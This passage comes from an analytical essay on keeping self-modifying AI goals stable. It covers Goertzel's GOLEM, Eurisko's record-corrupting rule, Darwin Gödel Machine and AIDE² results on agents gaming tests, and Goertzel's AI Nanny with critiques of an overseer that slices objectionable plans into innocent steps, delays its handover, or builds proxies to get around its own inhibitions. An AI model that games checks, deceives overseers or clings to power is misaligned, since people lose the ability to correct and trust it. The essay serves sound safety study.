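In his reply to Tim Tyler, Goertzel held that GOLEM could wirehead itself only by modifying its structure or its Goal Evaluator. The case of Eurisko, an early self-modifying program described in Yampolskiy's survey, partly supports him. Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko in the late 1970s to revise its own rules in search of interesting discoveries. One night it changed its rules so that making no errors was worth as much as making a productive discovery. It then did nothing until morning, since that produced no errors. Lenat responded by separating the code that assigned value from the code that Eurisko could modify, much as GOLEM separates the Goal Evaluator from the Operating Program.

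But Eurisko also produced a rule that got a high rating by corrupting the records, without changing how ratings worked. The rule searched for other highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, so it appeared partly responsible for their success. GOLEM also has records, in the Historical Repository, and their contents have to keep changing even if their structure is fixed.

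Suppose a new Operating Program alters the settings of the town's contamination sensor so that it always reports clean water. The water is contaminated in three of the next ten months, but the Historical Repository records ten clean months. One Predictor estimates the true chance of contamination and gives 0.3 every month. A second estimates what the sensor will report and gives 0 every month. Against the records, the first Predictor has an average squared error of 0.09 and the second has an error of 0. The Tester therefore ranks the second Predictor higher, and that Predictor will give a high rating to any program that keeps the sensor reporting clean water.

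The Goal Evaluator still scores safe water at 100, but it is scoring a false description of the world. Goertzel's reply therefore works only if the descriptions the Evaluator receives are true.

Many researchers expected an advanced agent to avoid this kind of self-deception. Yampolskiy quotes Omohundro's example of a chess machine that values the number of games it wins and keeps a count in memory. If the machine correctly represents winning, it will recognize that raising the count wins no games. Daniel Dewey similarly argued that a well-designed utility function takes the reliability of sensors into account, so the agent would discount their readings if it had evidence of tampering.

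GOLEM could partly use this defence, because the Historical Repository also records the system's actions, including the change to the sensor. A carefully designed Tester could discard the readings taken after the change, or compare them with hospital admissions. But Goertzel specified a simple, hard-wired Tester, and its builders would have to anticipate how a later program might corrupt the data. Omohundro's argument likewise depends on a correct model of winning, and in GOLEM the Tester can only check the model against the recorded count.

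The formal work that Yampolskiy reviews also gives mixed support to Goertzel's reply. In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied how several idealised agents would behave if they could modify themselves. An agent that seeks only to preserve its original code will not choose to change it. Goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents will change their code when pressure from the environment makes this the way to maximise their utility. A reinforcement learner will readily use a "delusion box", a device that lets it control its own observations, because its reward is one of those observations.

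GOLEM combines two of these agents, because it seeks a goal that includes preserving its own structure. The reassuring result covers an agent whose only aim is preservation, but GOLEM has other aims too. As in the earlier example, a severe enough drought could lead it to give up its structure in exchange for water. A proof that the structure lasts would have to rule out such exchanges, either by making preservation outweigh everything else or by limiting what GOLEM could get from the world in return.

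Goertzel also assumed that nobody would interfere with the hardware. Yampolskiy expected a hidden or hard-wired reward function to work for early systems, including those less intelligent than humans, but to backfire in a superintelligent one. The system might break the protection, have a third party break it, or pressure its designers once it realised that they had limited its access. A system that wants to preserve its Goal Evaluator has no reason to do these things. Hard-wiring would therefore mainly matter if the system no longer wanted to preserve it, and Yampolskiy's argument is that the protection might then soon fail. He concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for sufficiently capable self-improving systems.

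### Letting the goals change

An adaptive GOLEM becomes more attractive the more we doubt that a fixed Goal Evaluator can stay right. *OpenCog Hyperon* describes a version whose top-level goals can change with experience, but usually much more slowly than the rest of the system. The paper calls this the more interesting way to use GOLEM, but describes the dynamics of the system's goals as "not at all well understood at the moment".

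Slower change gives people more time to notice a problem, but only if it is slow in calendar time. Suppose the goals change once for every 100 changes to the Operating Program. If the program changes once a day, the goals change three or four times a year. If a more capable system revises its program every minute, the goals change about 14 times a day.

The paper also suggests that a very powerful mind might keep a history of its earlier versions, assess what they would think of the current one and sometimes roll back. This could help more, because it could catch a series of small changes, like the 60 steps in the 100-unit network, each of which looked acceptable when the system made it. But the current version still decides when to roll back, and its goals may have changed so much that it ignores their objections.

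Goertzel suspected that an adaptive GOLEM would tend towards compassion, but he offered this only as an intuition. Elsewhere in the paper he gave some reasons for optimism about AGI in general. He thought that anger, jealousy and egocentricity might largely be products of human evolution rather than necessary parts of intelligence. He also expected that giving early AGI systems compassionate work, such as healthcare and education, would bias them towards compassion.

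These reasons mostly concern how an AGI would start out. An attractor would also need some process that restores compassion after a revision weakens it, and Goertzel didn't identify one. He saw no rational reason to expect that such systems would end up wireheading themselves. However, Eurisko is at least a weak precedent, since it could change its own values and ended up valuing inactivity. It was far too simple to understand what it had done, so it provides little evidence about a superhuman AGI.

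### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The closest existing systems to GOLEM are coding agents that rewrite their own code, with an outside test to select among the versions. The best known is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which started with a single agent made up of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent could rewrite the code around the language model, such as its tools and the steps it followed to solve a problem, but not the model itself.

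In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version then attempted ten programming problems, and more if it did well. It joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found it useful to keep lower-scoring versions, because the line that led to their best agent included two that did worse than their parents.

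The best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, which come from real software projects, while the original agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included better ways to view and edit files, and a step that made several attempts at a problem and chose the best. The changes also improved results with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the SWE-bench run had not used, the best agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench problems and the original solved 19%.

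The Polyglot results may also show the selection problem described earlier. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 problems that guided the search but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. Chance could explain much of the gap, since 50 problems is a small sample, but a search that favours versions with inflated test scores would be expected to produce a gap in this direction.

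Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but warned that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, self-modification could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. In a side experiment on reducing the agents' false statements, one version raised its score by defeating the check instead of solving the problem.

### Later systems and the fixed test

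A regress similar to Goertzel's evaluator regress arises in work on the improvement procedure itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a hand-written step turns test results into instructions for the next change, and the agents can't modify that step. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted to remove this limit in *Hyperagents*. They pointed out that adding another system to improve the improver only moves the limit up a level, and repeating this leads to an infinite regress. They instead combined the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies agents into one program that can edit both.

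The resulting system did about as well as the original on coding and much better at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Improvement procedures it developed on the last two tasks also helped it produce better agents for grading olympiad mathematics. But in the main experiments, the system could not change the evaluation or the method of choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give preliminary results from letting it change that method, and they do not claim to have shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

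The solution to the regress of improvers doesn't transfer easily to the regress of evaluators. A program can safely experiment with its own way of improving because a fixed test shows whether the experiment worked. If the program could also change the test, a higher score might mean only that the new test was easier.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several other related designs. One of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. GOLEM would similarly choose a new Searcher by the quality of the programs it finds.

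The most useful evidence on gaming comes from AIDE², a Weco AI system described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). An agent sees a public score while it works on a task, but the outer loop uses a private grade, from data the agent never sees, to decide whether to keep a rewritten agent. In an eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. That human-designed agent also proposed the rewrites throughout the main run, so the system was less self-referential than its description suggests.

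The researchers then tested the agents on a kind of programming task not used in the selection. They measured how often an agent improved its visible score without a matching improvement in the real result. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent.

This is encouraging, although the final agent still gamed about a third of the tasks. Hiding the grade may be part of the reason for the improvement. GOLEM as Goertzel described it has no such separation, but its builders could add one by keeping some of the Historical Repository from the Searcher and the Predictors. The change is also a warning for GOLEM, because the rate improved by 23 percentage points even though nobody was selecting for that. Another trait that the grade ignored could have worsened by as much while the grade still rose.

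### How these systems differ from GOLEM

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors run each new version and measure what it does, so they don't need a Predictor to foresee its effects on the world. This works for programming problems because an agent can attempt them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where failures do little harm. But a town can't try out ten ways of running its water supply for a year and keep the best. The success of these systems therefore doesn't show that a Predictor could foresee a new version's effects on the world, which is the hardest part of GOLEM.

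Their tests also don't measure whether an agent would preserve its goal. GOLEM is supposed to protect its Goal Evaluator because its goal gives a low score to futures without the evaluator. The coding agents have no comparable reason to protect their benchmarks. People placed the tests and the selection process beyond the agents' reach, restricted what the agents could run and watched the results. These experiments are evidence that a fixed outer loop can produce better agents, at least for several rounds of improvement, but the agents never had the chance to remove that loop.

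Zhang, Hu and colleagues raise the possibility of adding a part that the system can't modify, with the power to evaluate the rest and halt it. That would make their machine more like a fixed GOLEM.

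## The AI Nanny: an overseer built to resist changing itself

Loosemore's design and GOLEM both let an AI keep rewriting itself but try to preserve its goals. Goertzel's AI Nanny, an overseer meant to delay superintelligence, would instead be built with a strong inclination not to change its own goals or intelligence.

### Why Goertzel wanted an overseer

Goertzel made the case in a magazine essay, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He expected technology to keep accelerating towards a "Singularity", in which machines far more intelligent than people would transform the world in ways nobody can foresee and that could bring anything from bliss to extinction. He also worried about what people might do before then, and asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining terrorists who wanted to bring down civilisation, first with the technology of 2011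 and then with that of twenty years later.

Goertzel's argument for building an AI Nanny has five premises. Halting technological progress is not practical. As it continues, small groups will be able to do more damage with less skill and money, and people will become less able to monitor what others are building. An AI Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would reliably produce a good Singularity. Finally, a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. Goertzel considered the factual premises likely but not certain, and concluded that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea.

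Goertzel had considered other responses. The futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed giving up only selected lines of dangerous research, but Goertzel doubted that slow-moving regulators could enforce this without something like a Nanny. Technology critics such as Bill Joy wanted to give up much more, but Goertzel replied that if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see this as an opportunity rather than follow its example. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would solve the problem if it existed, but Goertzel wrote that "nobody has any idea how to do such a thing".

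The most important claim is that a Nanny is easier to build than a Friendly AI. If a safe Nanny needs the same breakthroughs, there is little reason to build it first.

### Two hundred years or forever

The AI Nanny in Goertzel's 2011 essay would hold power for up to 200 years, a figure he admitted was arbitrary. During that time, people would work out what kind of Singularity they wanted and how to bring it about safely. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves.

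Goertzel also discussed a permanent version in a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humans or human-level AIs will have given up trying to create one. Goertzel offered the Nanny as a plausible way this could happen, whether people designed it to delay the Singularity or to prevent it forever. He could use the permanent version as an example of what humanity might choose without endorsing it. His premise about long restraints in the 2011 essay counts against a permanent Nanny.

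A wiki entry on GreaterWrong, a site that republishes material from the forum LessWrong, adds a version of the Nanny that lasts until certain conditions are met. Goertzel suggested something similar in case nobody had solved the hard problems after 200 years. People could then launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control.

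Repeated renewals could make a temporary Nanny permanent. When David Althaus shared the essay on LessWrong in *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), Richard Kennaway replied by comparing the plan to British income tax. Robert Peel introduced the present tax in 1842 as a temporary measure. It still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time.

Goertzel supported the Nanny reluctantly. He said that he hated bosses and bureaucracies, that the idea irritated him, and that it was "odious" in the way government is, unpleasant but apparently necessary. He called the essay a "call to brains" instead of a call to arms because he wanted people to analyse the proposal and look for better ones. By 2024 he had doubts about guardian AIs.

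### What the Nanny would be told to do

Goertzel described the Nanny's intelligence as only mildly superhuman, but he said it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems covering the internet and the physical world. It would also control a huge number of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in homes and other buildings.

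It would choose its actions by calculating which ones best serve an explicit set of goals, much like the planners Loosemore objected to. Its builders would program in seven goals:

- a strong inhibition against changing these goals
- a strong inhibition against changing its general intelligence rapidly
- a strong inhibition against acts that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand
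- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
- a mandate to keep an open mind when thoughtful, intelligent people suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals
- a mandate to give up power to a smarter AI before 200 years have passed
- a mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, housing and computers

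Goertzel presented this as a sketch of a general class of systems and expected any real Nanny to differ from it. He didn't say how strong a "strong" inhibition is. In a system that chooses by calculation, an inhibition counts against an action, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. The builders could make some inhibitions absolute, but they would then have to decide what the Nanny should do when two absolute requirements conflict.

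### Fewer and smaller changes

GOLEM is designed to reduce the chance that each revision damages its goals, while the Nanny is designed to make fewer and smaller revisions. If each revision has a 0.999 probability of leaving the goals intact, as assumed earlier, then over 200 years a Nanny that revised itself once a year would have an 82% chance of keeping its goals, and one that revised itself once a decade would have a 98% chance. Smaller revisions might also fail less often, since people and the Nanny itself could check them more thoroughly.

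The time limit helps in the same way. With one revision a year, a Nanny meant to last 2,000 years would have only a 14% chance of keeping its goals to the end. Goertzel accepted the drawback that the Nanny could not make itself dramatically more intelligent while it ruled.

However, the inhibition covers only rapid changes in intelligence. Few people would call growth of 2% a year rapid, but if some measure of the Nanny's ability, such as its planning speed, grew at that rate, it would be about 52 times as high after 200 years. By then the Nanny might no longer be the mildly superhuman system its builders had tested.

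The Nanny's goals could also drift without any deliberate self-modification. In a comment on Althaus's post, jimrandomh liked the idea of limiting an AI's self-improvement, but pointed out that the world changes, and so do the definitions the AI uses to make sense of it. This is the representation drift that Herd and colleagues describe. The Nanny couldn't avoid this drift by refusing to learn, because it has to understand each new technology well enough to recognise a threat.

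The word "human" might cause trouble, for example, because the Nanny's programmed goals would read the same whether or not the word included digital copies of people. Goertzel hoped one day to make several copies of himself, some of which would merge with other minds. Suppose the world has 10 billion people and one of them makes 40 billion digital copies. If copies count as human, they make up 80% of the population, so one person's opinions determine what a large majority would oppose. If they don't count, the Nanny has no mandate to protect them from disease or death.

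When critics asked why the Nanny wouldn't adopt goals that suited it better, Goertzel asked what would make it do so. He regarded the saying "power corrupts" as a fact about human psychology, not a law of intelligence. An AI whose architecture inclines it toward certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. This is a good answer to the fear that the Nanny will decide to become a dictator. But like Yudkowsky's argument from present goals, it covers only changes the system chooses, and the Nanny's goals could also change through what it learns.

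### A rival that improves faster

The Nanny's resistance to changing itself would be a weakness if somebody else built an AI without it. Goertzel answered this objection by comparing the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison is reasonable while the rivals are human researchers, but not once one of their projects begins improving itself.

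Suppose a hidden AI starts with a tenth of the Nanny's ability and doubles it every month. It will overtake the Nanny during the fourth month, since the Nanny has barely changed. The Nanny therefore has about three months to find it. The Nanny is also mandated to end the shortage of computers, which makes the search harder by giving every secret project more hardware.

If the Nanny finds the rival late, its goal of keeping control of the world conflicts with its goal of avoiding rapid self-improvement. Suppose it counts losing control as a loss of 100 points and rapid self-improvement as a loss of 50. Improving itself would cut its chance of losing control to 5%, for an expected loss of 55 points. If its chance of losing control without the improvement is 40%, holding back has an expected loss of 40 points, so it holds back. If that chance is 70%, the expected loss from holding back rises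 to 70 points, so it improves itself.

The Nanny would then rewrite itself in an emergency, with little time to check for damage to its goals. A penalty of 1,000 points would prevent this, but the Nanny would then accept a 70% chance of losing control to an AI that nobody had designed to be safe. The low penalty also makes sabotage possible, because someone who wanted the Nanny to change could fake evidence of a rival.

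### Omohundro on inner aversions

The Nanny might look for ways around its inhibitions even without a rival. In a 2008 conference talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro argued that nearly any sufficiently powerful AI will try to improve itself, because more efficient algorithms would help it pursue its goals for the rest of its existence. If its makers block access to its machine code to stop this, it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve.

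He then considered putting the restraint inside the AI by giving it a "revulsion" to changing itself, so that even thinking about editing its source code made it feel sick. He thought the AI would treat this as another problem to solve. It might build proxy agents to do the computations it could not bring itself to install. Or it might write a second program that runs on top of its original code, and improve that program as much as it liked while leaving the original unchanged. Greater intelligence would still be useful to the AI, and the revulsion makes only one route to it unpleasant.

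The AI Nanny could leave its own code unchanged and still come to rely on a system whose goals drift. A better planner would make it easier to prevent a home-made plague, for example. The Nanny is reluctant to upgrade its own planning, but the robot factories it controls could build a separate planning machine for it to consult, and that machine could design a better one. After several rounds, the Nanny might be approving plans it could no longer understand. Any drift in its adviser's goals would affect the world as much as drift in its own.

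Goertzel called Omohundro's original paper an instant classic but thought its arguments were mainly evolutionary. He wrote that they apply to an AI competing for survival with others of similar power, while the Nanny would have no equals and would work to prevent any from emerging. This doesn't fit the argument Omohundro made in the talk. He did say that economic competition and evolution push agents towards rational behaviour, but he added that competition removes only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, while an AI examining its own structure would have reason to remove every weakness it could find. A better planner would be useful to an AI even if it had no competitors.

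Goertzel could have drawn a better reply from the same talk. Omohundro expected AIs to protect their utility functions, so the Nanny should protect its inhibitions, which would be part of its utility function. Its builders could also word the inhibitions more broadly. If the Nanny were averse to bringing any much smarter system into existence, by whatever means, the aversion would apply equally to building an adviser and to upgrading itself. Omohundro's objection, though strong against an aversion to one kind of act, is weaker against an aversion to the result. But the broad wording would also cover the successor that the Nanny is supposed to hand over to, so the builders would need an exception for it, and the Nanny might find other uses for the exception.

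Omohundro also described a case, which he credited to Carl Shulman, in which an agent would choose to change its utility function. In a conflict, the agent could adopt a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even if doing so badly hurt the agent, and tell its opponents, who would then have a reason to leave it alone. A Nanny trying to deter secret AI projects worldwide would be in this sort of conflict. Its mandate to block rivals would give it a reason to adopt such a desire, though its inhibition against changing its goals would discourage this.

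### Human approval and human correction

Goertzel wanted people to have some influence over the Nanny through what they would oppose and the mistakes they pointed out to it. On LessWrong, jimrandomh found problems with both forms of influence.

Whether people object to a plan depends heavily on how someone presents it. A plan may be too complicated for anyone to object to. The Nanny could also divide an objectionable plan into pieces that look innocent. Most people would oppose a microphone in every bedroom, for example, but they might welcome free smoke alarms, then an update that lets the alarms detect a call for help, then another that stores recordings in case a doctor needs them. After the Nanny had served them well for fifty years, people might trust it so much that they opposed nothing.

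The Nanny would break this rule by taking power if most people opposed the takeover. Goertzel thought installing it would require either much closer cooperation between governments than exists today, or one party creating it without asking everyone else's permission.

Goertzel included the mandate to listen to corrections to address a different worry, that the builders might state the goals imprecisely and then be unable to fix them. He called this a tough problem without a perfect solution, and conceded that the Nanny might misinterpret the mandate and become closed-minded. He also imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw soon after the launch, too late to undo it, but offered no remedy.

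jimrandomh called the mandate a "security hole", because a system that is open to good corrections is also open to bad ones. Suppose that over 200 years people make 1,000 suggestions about what the Nanny's goals really mean, of which 100 are right. The Nanny correctly judges 90% of the suggestions of each kind. It will accept 90 of the right ones and also 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the changes it makes will be mistakes. It could be stricter and accept only 1% of the wrong suggestions, or nine. If it then also accepted only 40% of the right ones, 60 genuine errors would remain.

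None of these changes would violate the inhibition against modifying the Nanny's goals, because the text of the goals would stay the same and only their interpretation would change. The inhibition is therefore much weaker than it looks. But if it also covered interpretations, the Nanny could not correct its mistakes.

jimrandomh suggested that the Nanny listen only to a trusted group of exceptionally good thinkers, provided that they kept their sanity and values as they aged. This would reduce the number of bad suggestions, but it would give great power to a small group whose own values could drift. Goertzel's comparison with chimps is awkward here too. A person supervising a room of chimps would rarely take their advice about what their instructions meant.

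Goertzel also considered the possibility that the Nanny's builders would give it a secret override that made it obey only them. He thought they would have good reason not to, since anyone who suspected the override existed might capture and torture them for the password. He hoped that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk.

### The handover

The Nanny is supposed to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its goals, and an AI intelligent enough to replace it is one of them. jimrandomh pointed out that preparing a successor would take research and prototypes, which the Nanny has a mandate to stop. Carl Shulman replied that Goertzel probably meant it to block only unauthorised or unsupervised work. That reading seems sensible, but it means the Nanny, or somebody it trusts, supervises the development of its replacement.

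The Nanny would also have good reasons to wait. Suppose it regards a bad successor as a loss of 1,000 points and each year past the deadline as a loss of 2. If another year of research lowers the chance of a bad successor by half a percentage point, waiting reduces the expected loss by 5 points and adds a loss of 2, so the Nanny waits. If that chance is 20% when the deadline arrives and keeps falling at the same rate, the Nanny will stay in power for another 40 years. It can also influence the rate, since it decides which research is safe enough to allow.

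A Nanny that delayed in this way would be pursuing its goals exactly as written, so the delay wouldn't be goal drift. It might even be right to wait. But outsiders would find it hard to tell a careful Nanny from one that had come to value staying in power.

A much larger penalty for missing the deadline would make the handover happen on time but could also make it reckless. The goal in Goertzel's list requires the successor to be more intelligent but doesn't require it to be safe. If nobody has worked out how to build a safe successor by year 200, a Nanny that meets the deadline will hand the world to an unsafe one. Launching the Nanny again, as Goertzel suggests, would avoid this, but somebody would have to change the deadline in a system that strongly resists changes to its goals. It would be better to write the conditions for an extension into the original goals, although the Nanny would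 then have to judge whether its own extension was justified.

Goertzel seems not to have settled whether the Nanny could give up control early. The list has it do so "within 200 years", which would permit a handover after 20. But when a critic complained that people who solved the problem in 20 years would have to wait another 180, he agreed and recommended patience. He expected life under a working Nanny to be pleasant.

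### Is a Nanny easier to build than a Friendly AI?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Singularity Institute, objected in 2012 that an AI Nanny would not be much easier to build than Friendly AI. According to the GreaterWrong entry, they argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most, and perhaps all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

The builders of a Nanny must put complicated human concepts into a machine smarter than themselves. They must make sure it interprets those concepts as intended, continues to do so as it learns, and doesn't manipulate the people it consults. They have to get this right on the first serious attempt, because the Nanny will control the world's robots. As jimrandomh argued, an AI with limited intelligence and full control of the world has most of the same safety problems as a full Friendly AI.

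In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov said a Nanny seemed even harder to build than a Friendly AI, because it needs everything a Friendly AI needs and must also carry out a specific wish. Goertzel had already heard this argument and found it "wholly implausible". He thought that keeping goals fixed through radical self-improvement posed hard philosophical and technical problems, to be followed by unforeseeable engineering ones, and that creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involves uncertainty that nobody can remove. By contrast, he considered the Nanny "merely" a very large and very difficult engineering project, comparable in ambition to the Manhattan Project and possible within a couple of decades.

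Goertzel is partly right, because the Nanny's builders don't have to show that its goals will survive unlimited self-improvement, which is the hardest part of Yudkowsky's plan. They also don't have to decide what humanity should eventually become. A Nanny with an unimaginative idea of human welfare might make people's lives dull for two centuries, while a superintelligence might impose the same idea forever.

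But the damage ends after two centuries only if the Nanny gives up control on schedule. If its goals are wrong or have drifted, it may not. The time limit therefore reduces the harm from a mediocre but reliable Nanny, and gives much less protection against an unsafe one. Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection still holds in a slightly weaker form. A Nanny avoids one very hard problem, but the remaining problems are also hard, and failing to solve them could cause a catastrophe.

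The difficulty of building a Nanny also depends on the AGI's architecture. Goertzel thought it would be fairly easy to turn an AGI into a Nanny if it already had explicit goals, as his own OpenCog design did. He expected it to be harder with an AGI that copied the human brain and whose designers had a weak understanding of how it represented things. Today's language models present the same difficulty because they have no explicit list of goals to which an inhibition could be added. If AGI develops from them, the Nanny will be harder to build than he expected.

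jimrandomh saw a more modest use for the idea. Developers could stop an AI from improving itself for a limited time while they tested it, without giving it control of anything important. Goertzel also wanted people to get a feel for a Nanny before giving it too much power. A short test would avoid the problems of the handover and of two centuries of learning, but it would not hold off anyone else's superintelligence, which is the purpose of a Nanny.

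### Turchin's narrow version

Alexey Turchin, a researcher on global risks, accepted much of this criticism. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, he assumed that nobody can build a safe self-improving superintelligence. He considered Goertzel's Nanny a superintelligence too, and hard to control for the same reasons. He proposed doing its job with narrow AI, meaning systems that are good at particular tasks but lack general intelligence. Their power would come mainly from enormous amounts of data.

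Turchin's "AI Police" would monitor every research centre capable of building a dangerous AI and look for signs of forbidden work, much as intelligence agencies look for terrorists. A government would first need enough of an advantage over all the others to impose this. He thought the most likely candidate was the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, probably the United States or China. The government would take over the world, install the surveillance, and then either ban advanced AI research or allow it slowly along some safe path.

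There is a stronger case that this version is easier. Turchin cites Alex Mennen's argument that an AI which doesn't go through an explosive rise in intelligence is simpler to align, because people can monitor its goals more easily and it will interpret those goals more like they do. A program that matches faces or searches financial records also has no goals of its own that would lead it to look for a way around its limits, so Omohundro's argument barely applies to it.

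But a less intelligent overseer is also more likely to make mistakes. Suppose 10 million people have the skills to help build a dangerous AI and 100 of them are secretly doing so. A system that judges 99% of people correctly will find about 99 of the 100 and accuse about 100,000 innocent people. Finding 99 may not be enough if the one it misses can succeed alone. Human investigators would have to examine all the accusations, so safety would depend on them at least as much as on the software.

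The people in charge would also be a source of drift. Turchin warned that the world government might become totalitarian or be taken over by corrupt officials who mainly wanted to profit and stay in power. The programs would keep following their instructions as those instructions changed. Goertzel hoped to avoid this by giving the Nanny goals that its builders couldn't quietly replace. Turchin's version gives up that protection for software that is easier to control.

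The attempt to gain power could itself be disastrous, because a government that overestimated its advantage might start a world war. Turchin expected any such advantage to last no more than about a year. He wrote that there is "nothing good about such a plan" and that he was describing what a hypothetical rational agent would logically do, not recommending it. He would have preferred countries to cooperate through the United Nations. But he ended by suggesting that the narrow AI approach might be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence. His plan also depended on narrow AI advancing while general AI lagged behind, and AI systems have become much more general since he wrote.

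*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) places several possible Nannies on a scale. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. Goertzel's version is the most intelligent. The intermediate versions are a network of narrow AI police and a large international system that relies more on stored knowledge than reasoning. The scale also includes an "AI king", a simulated human mind running at high speed, which might keep human values but would be very controversial.

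For the international system, Turchin and colleagues suggest a physical obstacle to self-improvement instead of an inhibition. The system would consist of many opaque neural networks, so it could not easily work out how to improve itself. It would also be too large to escape over the internet. The opacity might slow deliberate self-modification, but people would find the networks just as hard to understand, and would have trouble checking whether the system's goals had drifted as it learned.

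Turchin and colleagues hope for a "Goldilocks" level of intelligence, high enough for the Nanny to control AI research and low enough for people to control the Nanny. There may be no such level. The Nanny must be able to recognise and stop the most capable AI anyone might secretly build, which will take more intelligence as hardware and research improve. People's ability to control the Nanny may not improve as quickly. A Nanny that starts at the right level could therefore become too weak within a few decades, and its operators would have to choose between making it more intelligent and letting a rival overtake it.

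## Metagoals: Goertzel's later attempt to control how goals change

In December 2024, Goertzel rejected several kinds of protection that his earlier designs had used. He listed four common ways to control how an AI's goals change: making part of the system unchangeable, putting "guardrails" in its motivation, appointing one AI as another's guardian, and having several AIs watch each other. His "strong feeling" was that none of these would be viable for AGI at or above human level. He proposed giving the AI metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change.

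### The case against fixed parts and guardians

Goertzel expected an AI with some unchangeable parts and some very adaptable ones to find ways to use the adaptable parts to get around the unchangeable ones. It might also ask, bribe or negotiate with people or other AIs to change the parts it couldn't change itself. Human goals are ambiguous and keep evolving, so he doubted that a precise copy of any one set of them would be coherent. He also argued that adding more watchers guarantees nothing unless they have suitable motives. He called each of these points a "rats-nest of complexity" and discussed it only briefly.

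The first objection applies directly to a fixed GOLEM. Like Yampolskiy's doubts about hard-wiring, though, it matters mainly if GOLEM stops wanting to keep its fixed parts. The point about human goals is more damaging, because a fixed Goal Evaluator holds the kind of precise copy of those goals that Goertzel had come to distrust.

The AI Nanny is a guardian whose inhibitions are guardrails. If a guardian is safe only with the right motives, building one moves the problem of motivation from the other AIs to the guardian. The reasons Goertzel gave in 2024 suggest that the Nanny's inhibitions would not hold, but they don't refute his earlier claim that a Nanny is easier to build than a Friendly AI.

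Metagoals are also closer to guardrails than Goertzel's list suggests, because the Nanny's inhibition against changing its goals is a goal about how goals may change. He sees a difference in that metagoals should be "tightly integrated" into the system's motivation, its model of itself and its view of the world. The system would then have no separate barrier to get around.

Some designers still prefer fixed parts. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* describes agents with five layers of goals, with an "immutable safety constitution" at the top. An agent can adopt a new subgoal by itself only if the change is reversible, has a measurable result, stays within a time or money budget and gives the agent no new permissions. It needs the owner's approval to change its founding mission. This design could work well for limited agents even if Goertzel is right about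 AGI.

### Stable goals and slowly changing goals

Goertzel drew on a theory of "open-ended intelligence" by the philosopher David Weinbaum, also known as Weaver. According to this theory, an intelligent system is driven both to survive as a distinct individual and to grow into something its earlier versions could not have understood. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel wrote that an observer can often work out afterwards what goals such a system was pursuing, but that predicting its goals after a major transformation will generally be impossible or infeasible.

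He therefore offered designers two aims. The first is goal stability, which means the system keeps roughly the same top-level goals as it changes. He compared this to "reflective equilibrium", the philosopher John Rawls's term for a state in which someone's principles and particular judgements have come to support each other. The second is moderated goal evolution, which means the goals can keep changing, but only at a modest pace. For example, a medical AI might start with the goal of curing patients, shift towards preventing illness, and decades later aim mainly to help people enjoy their lives.

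Each aim comes in three versions. In the first, the system can change its ordinary goals but not the metagoal or the way it measures change. In the second, it can also change the metagoal gradually. In the third, it can gradually change the measure as well.

The simplest metagoal for goal stability asks the system to ensure that

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N)), where c < 1.

Here G(t) stands for the goals at time t, N is a length of time such as a month, and d measures how different two sets of goals are. Each month's change must be less than c times the previous month's. If c is 0.9 and the goals change by 0.1 in the first month, they must change by less than 0.09 in the second and less than 0.081 in the third.

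In moderated evolution, the system estimates the most its goals could plausibly have varied over a period, then tries to move that estimate closer to a chosen target. Goertzel also gave a simpler version that caps the change in each period at k.

None of these rules refers to the original goals. Under the first, monthly changes that shrink from 0.1 can still add up to nearly 1.0 if they all go in the same direction. A cap of 0.01 a month limits the pace of change but not the total, so the goals could still move by 1.2 in ten years.

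### How a contraction limits deviation

Most of Goertzel's argument for these rules rests on the Contraction Mapping Theorem. Let F be the rule that turns a system's present state into its state one period later. F is a contraction if it brings every pair of states closer together by at least a fixed proportion:

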